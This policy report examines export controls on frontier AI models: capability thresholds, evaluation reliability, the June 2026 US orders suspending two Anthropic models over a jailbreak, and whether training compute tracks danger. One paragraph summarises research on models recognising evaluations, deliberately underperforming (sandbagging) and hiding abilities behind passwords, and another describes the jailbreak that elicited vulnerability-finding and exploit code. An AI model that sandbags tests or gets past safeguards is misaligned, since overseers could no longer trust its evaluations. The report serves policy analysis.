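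Two developers announced results under their own thresholds in September 2026. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattack, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The definition therefore depends on what the model can do with its tools, not on its size or training compute. A committee of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

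Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers significant help with making known chemical and biological weapons. The model had not reached CB-2, which covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. California law requires each company to publish its framework and follow it, but Anthropic, not a public authority, chose these thresholds and decided whether its model had reached them.

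Developers can test a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack fairly directly, by giving it a copy of a real system and seeing whether it breaks in. They can't ethically let people build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, so they combine indirect evidence from virology exams, long sessions in which experts try to get useful advice from the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

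Even a careful experiment may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants with the model averaged about 63 percent, and those without it about 25 percent. Anthropic could not say whether this meant that the model had crossed the threshold then in force, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

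### What a test result is worth

A developer can test only a model that already exists. According to Heim and Koessler, forecasts of a model's abilities were still highly unreliable in 2024. Developers deal with this partly by testing unfinished versions, and some use growth in compute to decide when the next round of tests is due, so compute still serves as a first filter in the companies' own procedures. Waiting for test results does less harm under an export control than under a rule on development, because a company can keep the weights in the country until the tests are complete. However, the company loses the ability to plan, since it may spend a billion dollars on training before learning whether it can send the model to its own data centre in Brazil.

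Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the answer. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. A model trained with 10^26 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27. Heim and Koessler suggest a roughly tenfold safety margin when setting a compute line, which would not cover the top of that range. Testers can apply only the improvements they know of, and others may invent more after the model's release.

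Positive results on capability tests are much more reliable than negative ones. A model that breaks into a series of well-defended systems under realistic conditions has the ability, and no later test can show otherwise, whereas a failure may be due to the model or the testers. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached a threshold is therefore stronger evidence than Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2. It is also more credible because OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and the Critical designation was unwelcome news. The usual response to the weakness of negative results is to treat a model as over the line unless the developer can show that it is under it. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4. This approach will restrict some harmless models, which was also the objection to using compute.

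A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Recognition does no harm unless the model also underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that models instructed to sandbag could answer questions about dangerous subjects badly while answering others as well as before. Those experiments give little evidence of how often models sandbag without being told to.

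Testers have some defences. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover it. A developer can run this check because it has the weights, but an outside tester who can only send requests usually can't. Illinois also requires a developer to tell the state if a model uses deception to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it.

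The biggest problem for an export list is that developers set the thresholds and judge whether their own models have reached them. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack has no exact counterpart at other companies, so two models with the same abilities could receive different labels. A company can also revise its thresholds. At present, a designation mainly triggers the developer's own safeguards. If it also triggered an export ban, developers would lose sales by reporting candidly, even though the control would rely on their candour. Nuclear suppliers avoid this by leaving the classification to the licensing authority.

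Compute thresholds also rely on self-reporting. According to Ansari's hardware study, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking a developer's compute figure, although cloud companies' billing records could help. An investigator could later use such records to disprove a false figure, whereas a developer that chose easy capability tests may have made no false statement to disprove.

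### Outside evaluators

The most common remedy for the problems of self-assessment is outside review. Illinois has gone furthest in requiring it by law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and allow reading only on its own premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

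The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An audit would therefore expose a company that promised tests and skipped them. The auditor is not required to repeat the tests or to say whether the developer set its thresholds too high. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law lets the developer choose the testers and decide how much access they get.

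The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own specialists, tests models itself before release, by agreement with their developers. It has no product to sell, and it can try methods that a developer overlooked or did not want to try. But because testing is voluntary, a developer that expected a damaging result could decline to take part or limit what the institute sees. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that regulators might lack the expertise for this work, and they found no mature group of outside testers. The institute has partly addressed these concerns, but only for developers that give it access.

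Besides access to the model, a government that wanted to base export licences on capability would need to fix the tests, the tools the model may use, the time testers may spend and the score that counts as dangerous. Otherwise, officials in Washington and London could test the same weights and reach different verdicts. It would also have to keep much of the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. Other governments would then have to trust results they could not fully inspect, which the graphite entry has never required.

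## Naming models one at a time: the June 2026 orders to Anthropic

A government can also control a model without a general definition, by telling its developer that exporting that particular model now requires a licence. The only publicly known case dates from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed this requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, described the measure as the first export control to target specific AI models.

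### Why a government might name a model

Commerce used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specific item or transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. A July 2026 commentary on Mondaq gives the example of an April 2025 letter that required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of that letter is Nvidia's filing to investors.

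The clearest advantage of naming models one at a time is speed. Commerce wrote to Anthropic three days after the models came out, whereas BIS took 18 months to replace its 2025 rule. Officials can also act on new information the same day, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, without publishing details that attackers could use. And a developer can't design a model to avoid a future letter the way it can avoid a compute threshold by planning a training run to stop just short of 10^26 operations.

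A letter can also be more precise than a compute figure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, so an entry based on training compute would treat them alike. Officials can use a letter to restrict one without restricting the other, and can withdraw it as soon as the developer fixes the problem.

### From the shutdown to the release

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the company's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

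Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

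The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter.

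Americans could still have used the models lawfully, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nobody could use them by midnight, according to the Washington think tank R Street. Lutnick had explained how to apply for a licence, but individual licences poorly suit a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

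Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Commerce published no assessment of its own.

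The government may also have worried about Fable 5's safeguards more broadly. They blocked abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, so even a harmless bypass might be a reason to check the rest of them. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding one, and that it monitored use so that it could stop an attack quickly.

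On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with the "trusted partners" listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and agencies could now receive the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could vet its users.

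Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick recorded three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
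- to report malicious activity.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but accounts of Mythos 5 differ. Anthropic announced that day that it had restored access to both models, while the Mondaq commentary described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved US institutions later in July. The two documents closest to the decision explain most of the difference. Lutnick's letter, as Reuters reported it, ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over access for other partners, including foreign ones. The remaining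 limits on Mythos 5 therefore came from Anthropic's own policy and its understanding with the government, no longer from a licence requirement.

### Two legal grounds and two new readings

Lutnick invoked two powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce may place interim controls on a technology that is new or underlies many others, if national security depends on it. The second power, in section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

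Both provisions suit an urgent letter, but neither fits this one well. The Act mentions informing a person of a licence requirement as a form of interim control, but the technologies covered are those that an interagency process, with a period for public comment, has identified as essential. The letter came only three days after the models' release, so any such finding would have had to concern a broader class of AI technology. The military-intelligence provision is tied to named countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accept that public reports of the models' abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis.

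Lawyers also point to two new interpretations of export law. First, Commerce treated the model itself as the controlled item. The EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The design of a centrifuge rotor qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to make the rotor. Commerce did not say what Fable 5 was required for, and a skilled programmer can write an exploit without it. The 2025 rule avoided part of this problem by controlling a model's weights, which are at least an identifiable file.

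An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether Commerce could have relied on the models' outputs instead. If Fable 5 wrote out controlled technical information for a foreign user, Anthropic would plainly have released it. But Lutnick's letter named the models and no particular outputs. Most of the models' outputs did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release.

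Commerce's other new interpretation treated access as an export. When a customer abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer and the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years. Tech Policy Press observes that export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item, so it is hard to apply to a service that anyone can use at any time.

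The letter restricted a kind of use that the 2025 rule did not cover. According to the Mondaq commentary, Commerce could have resumed enforcing entry 4E091 in June 2026 without writing a new rule. That would not have affected Fable 5's customers, because they never received the weights.

If remote access counts as an export, much of American AI companies' foreign business could require licenses. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to other cloud products, particularly security tools that find software flaws, and to foreign employees who maintain AI systems. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities and claimed no authority over AI models in general.

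Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export attorney, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and presents a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The statute is broad, and Congress may have given Commerce some way to control a model even if this letter was not a proper use of that power.

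Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted without settling whether the order was lawful.

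### Objections from rivals and allies

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop model releases, under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that Commerce had no published standard and had not explained its concern in detail. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because everyone's safeguards have such gaps.

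Because the order set no standard, other developers could not tell which kind of jailbreak would bring them a similar letter. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. The system could help the companies agree on terms, but a government would still have to decide which score justifies a licence requirement.

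The White House treated OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, differently. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI had not yet launched the model, so officials could ask for a delay instead of ordering a recall. The result was similar, but customers denied access had no order to challenge in court. OpenAI said it did not want government access decisions to become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

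French President Emmanuel Macron raised the shutdown at a G7 lunch in June, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in the room. An American government able to "turn off the switch" overnight, he warned, would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies themselves. Semafor reports that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The 2025 rule had favoured 18 allied places, but Lutnick's first letter made no exception for any ally, and his second exempted American institutions first.

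The complaint matters for security as well as trade. A French hospital that runs on an American model must now consider that it might lose access to it overnight, for reasons nobody in France may see. It could instead use a downloadable model, which no foreign government can switch off. The Mondaq commentary points out that the leading downloadable models are Chinese. One of them, Kimi K3, topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

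The government said little in reply, and Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg on the first letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays the closest thing to a public reason, a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. When Commerce eased the order, its spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had worked diligently for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI. His statement is a fair answer to the complaint about delay, but it doesn't explain why the order covered allies or what another developer should do to avoid a similar order.

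### A class of models with a classified boundary

The government had already begun to design a more regular process. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which creates a category of "covered frontier models". Agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to qualify. The order sets no compute threshold for the category.

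Developers may ask whether a model under development falls into the category. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

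Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement ten days later. It did not contradict the order's text, because the clause limits only what agencies may do under that section and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. A developer can therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary process and still receive a letter imposing a licence requirement.

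The order defines a class of models by tested ability, as many critics of compute thresholds would prefer. But it covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The boundary is also secret. Officials may share test results with developers "as appropriate", but a customer, a foreign government or a new company can't find out in advance where the boundary is.

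The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it was still unpublished on 13 October and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

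The November 2026 chip rule still left the US control list without an entry for advanced closed models. For chips, however, it combines a public threshold with individual letters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can tell a particular company it needs a licence if the agency sees an unacceptable risk that the company's chips will end up in a restricted data centre. Other companies can still read the general rule and work out whether it applies to them.

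### Individual letters and the nuclear lists

Nuclear suppliers use a similar combination. When a government invokes their catch-all against an unlisted item, its evidence may be just as secret as the evidence against Fable 5. But the catch-all supplements published lists that cover most of the trade, so a graphite exporter can check the relevant entry before it signs a contract. Anthropic had no such entry to check before it released Fable 5.

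The lists also cover kinds of item, so any new rotor tube that meets the published figures falls under the existing entry, whoever makes it. Lutnick's letter covered two products from one company. It would not have covered a rival model with the same abilities, and Commerce would have had to decide whether a modified successor to Fable 5 needed a new letter. Other governments could not adopt the same control because they had no description of what made the models dangerous.

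Commerce could have followed its letter with a public entry on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A temporary entry for AI models could follow an emergency letter within weeks and apply to every developer equally. BIS would first have to identify the technical features that the dangerous models share, and would again have to decide whether to use training compute, test results or both.

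## Whether training compute tracks danger, and for how long

A public entry that applied to every developer would need to specify a property that dangerous models share and harmless ones lack. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and three American states have used training compute. This assumes that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous, and that the compute needed to reach a given level of danger stays roughly constant. Good evidence supports a loose version of the first assumption. The second is wrong, and on most estimates a fixed compute threshold is off by a factor of ten within about two years.

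### What scaling research has measured

The case for compute began with experiments in which researchers trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the error in predicting text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, so developers could use small runs to predict the loss of a much larger one. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that these "scaling laws" have held only for loss. Predictions of what a model can do are less reliable, and many are based on fewer than 100 models because each data point requires a training run. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically.

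Benchmark scores are closer to what a government cares about, though any one benchmark covers a narrow range. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the team work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the compute behind them. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and looked for the values that best reproduced the real scores through the formula

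expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On this scale the original GPT-4 of March 2023 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.65.

The team then compared capability with training compute, F, within families of models that shared the same data and methods. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

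C = k × ln(F) + b.

The slope k is the gain from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39, to capability. That is more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. More compute therefore increases capability within a family, although the estimate of how much rests on only twelve models, all from one company.

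Comparing models from different families is harder. The table shows some of the team's capability scores alongside training-compute estimates from Epoch AI's list of very large models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
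| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

The first four rows roughly support the proxy, but less than they seem to. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and Epoch inferred the figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from their benchmark scores, so those figures can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

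The last three rows are a problem for any fixed compute threshold. OpenAI's o4-mini is a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. It outscores GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, yet it probably falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. GPT-4.5 is probably above that threshold, and Opus 4 may be above the American one.

### General capability and danger in one field

A single capability score averages over many skills, and a government usually worries about only one or two of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one that uses images. Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark. Two models with equal scores and equal compute could therefore differ in how much they would help someone attack a computer network.

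The problem is clearest in biology. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, used six times that much compute, and that many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. She judged that these models did not carry clearly different risks from earlier ones. Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted to proteins could also work with biological sequences, but the lower threshold would probably not have covered them because such sequences were not their primary training data. A developer could deliberately avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data.

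Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so the general thresholds would not have covered any model in the field.

Training compute also doesn't measure safeguards. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models fall on the same side of a compute threshold. This matters more for a law about AI services offered to the public than for an export control on weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

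### How developers get more from the same compute

Researchers keep finding designs and training procedures that reach a given loss with fewer operations. Governments can't easily stop this by limiting chips, because much of the research takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

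Better data has a similar effect. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, so the model learns as much from fewer tokens. Hooker gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B still took only about a fifth as much compute, at roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to Falcon's 4 × 10^24.

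Post-training, the work done on a model after the long first stage of pre-training, has recently mattered most. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024 developers learned to train models to reason through problems step by step, and Epoch estimates that this let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Rules such as entry 4E091 do count post-training operations, but so few are needed that counting them barely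 changes the total.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known result. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the requirement for GPT-5 on that trend at 10^27 operations. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, although it performed better at many useful tasks. The formula from the Llama models gives an idea of the size of the break. GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, and to gain that much from compute alone OpenAI would have had to multiply its training run by

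e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28.

The answer ranges from about 16 to about 100, depending on which of the three Llama families' slopes is used. Part of the gain also comes from the extra computing GPT-5 does while it answers.

Epoch treats GPT-5 as an exception. It thinks OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release quickly and didn't yet have the data or experience to apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and developers could then increase it further only by making the whole training run bigger. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's figures also cover only the final training run, and GPT-5 was not cheap to develop. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion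 in 2025.

The break was more gradual than the focus on one model suggests, because the best models had already begun to fall behind the largest runs in training compute. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

### Distillation and inference compute

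In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". BIS tried to close this workaround with 4E091's rule on generated data. The student needs much less compute because it learns from worked answers instead of extracting the same patterns from raw text. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it mostly helps developers reproduce abilities that already exist. It therefore weakens a threshold meant to keep known abilities from certain actors more than one meant to give early warning of new abilities.

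Training thresholds ignore inference compute entirely. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a certain software flaw in 5 percent of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent.

The attacker can find the successful attempt by running each one against a copy of the target. If every attempt takes 10,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^17 operations for all 100, roughly a fifty-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. Repetition helps much less when checking an answer is slow and expensive, as it would be with instructions for growing a pathogen. Inference compute therefore weakens the proxy more for cyberattacks than for biology.

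Users can also give a model information that its training left out, which adds nothing to its training compute. Hooker points out that some models accept whole books as input, so a user can give a general model specialised biological data.

How far inference can substitute for training is uncertain. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model uses a single pass might need only 10^24 with heavy use of inference, but he gives no measurement for this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles, in which performance keeps improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. It adds that many methods stop helping sooner, and that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

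Counting inference compute toward the threshold is hard because the total would depend on what each user does with the model. A model could be below the threshold when its developer exported the weights and exceed it a week later through the customer's use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some systems. The rule would then need another test to separate those systems from the many ordinary models of the same size.

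Governments can still control inference through the large clusters it sometimes requires. An attacker who replaces training with inference needs the extra compute again for every problem, and will need a large cluster for demanding uses. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that governments might already be supervising such clusters if they monitor chips. The access rule of November 2026 similarly restricts chip rental whether the customer trains a model or runs one.

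### Hooker's objections and the replies

Hooker was head of Cohere's research laboratory when she published her essay in July 2024. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly and is too poorly understood to support a number written into law, though she doesn't deny that scale has produced large gains. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller figure, and no model then in use met the American threshold. Some known harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorised personal data, get worse with model size, but they appear in models far below both thresholds.

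She also lists ways a count of operations can mislead. A company can average several separately trained models into one, or chain weak models into a product more capable than any of them. The laws of the time did not specify which operations to add up, so a developer with an incentive to stay below the threshold would choose the counting method that gave the lowest total.

Better drafting can close some of these gaps, as BIS showed six months later with the notes to 4E091. Her doubts about mixture-of-experts designs also have a fairly simple answer, which is to count the operations actually performed. But drafting can't answer her main objection, that compute may be a poor guide to risk even when it is measured perfectly.

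Transformer defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. It conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones. The argument was reasonable before reasoning models arrived. GPT-5 makes "consistently" hard to defend, although the leading models still come from companies that can afford very large training runs. A threshold set well below the largest runs would probably have covered GPT-5, but one set at their level might not have.

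Heim and Koessler call the choice between compute and tested capability "misguided" because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds. If compute only selects which models to examine, a rough ranking is enough, and most of Hooker's counterexamples weaken the case for it only a little. But a first filter that misses o4-mini has still failed, since nobody tests a model that the filter doesn't select. Hooker's argument is strongest against a control like 4E091, under which the compute figure largely decided what a company could export.

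Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the dangers they are concerned about, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. She compares this with the European Union's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so rises with wages. The scheme would give officials a predictable workload and always include some models already in use.

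The comparison also shows why the scheme would work badly as an export control. The EU measures poverty relative to other people's incomes, but a model's ability to help make a weapon doesn't depend on how capable other models are. If every new model could help make one, a percentile rule would still exempt at least nine in ten. An exporter would also have to wait for its competitors' results before it knew whether its own model needed a licence.

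### Where the line of January 2025 would be now

The methods that save compute can be summarised in one number. Let r be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. From January 2025, when BIS published its rule, to November 2026, when it repealed it, is 1.84 years. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start then takes

10^26 ÷ r^1.84

at the end. The answer depends heavily on r, and researchers disagree about its value.

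The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training by Ho and others, which found that the compute requirement halved every eight months, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). That makes r about 2.8. The 2024 study measured progress in predicting text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 by a different method. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. The paper divides the growth rate of that length by how strongly the length responds to compute, subtracts the growth of compute, and attributes the remainder to better methods. The result includes post-training, but the figure for the response to compute comes from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama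 3.1.

Ho and colleagues' benchmark study gives a central estimate of 6. In their formula, better methods appear as a rise in b, which went up by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so that

r = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes r greatly. Llama 2 alone gives an r of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Across all three model families, r ranges from 1 to 50 once statistical uncertainty is included. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. They also excluded distilled models, so a developer who can copy a stronger model may save more compute than their estimate suggests.

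Some estimates are higher still. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 from the literature. This report uses 16 to represent the faster estimates.

| r | Compute needed in November 2026 for what took 10^26 in January 2025 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 3.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 22 months |
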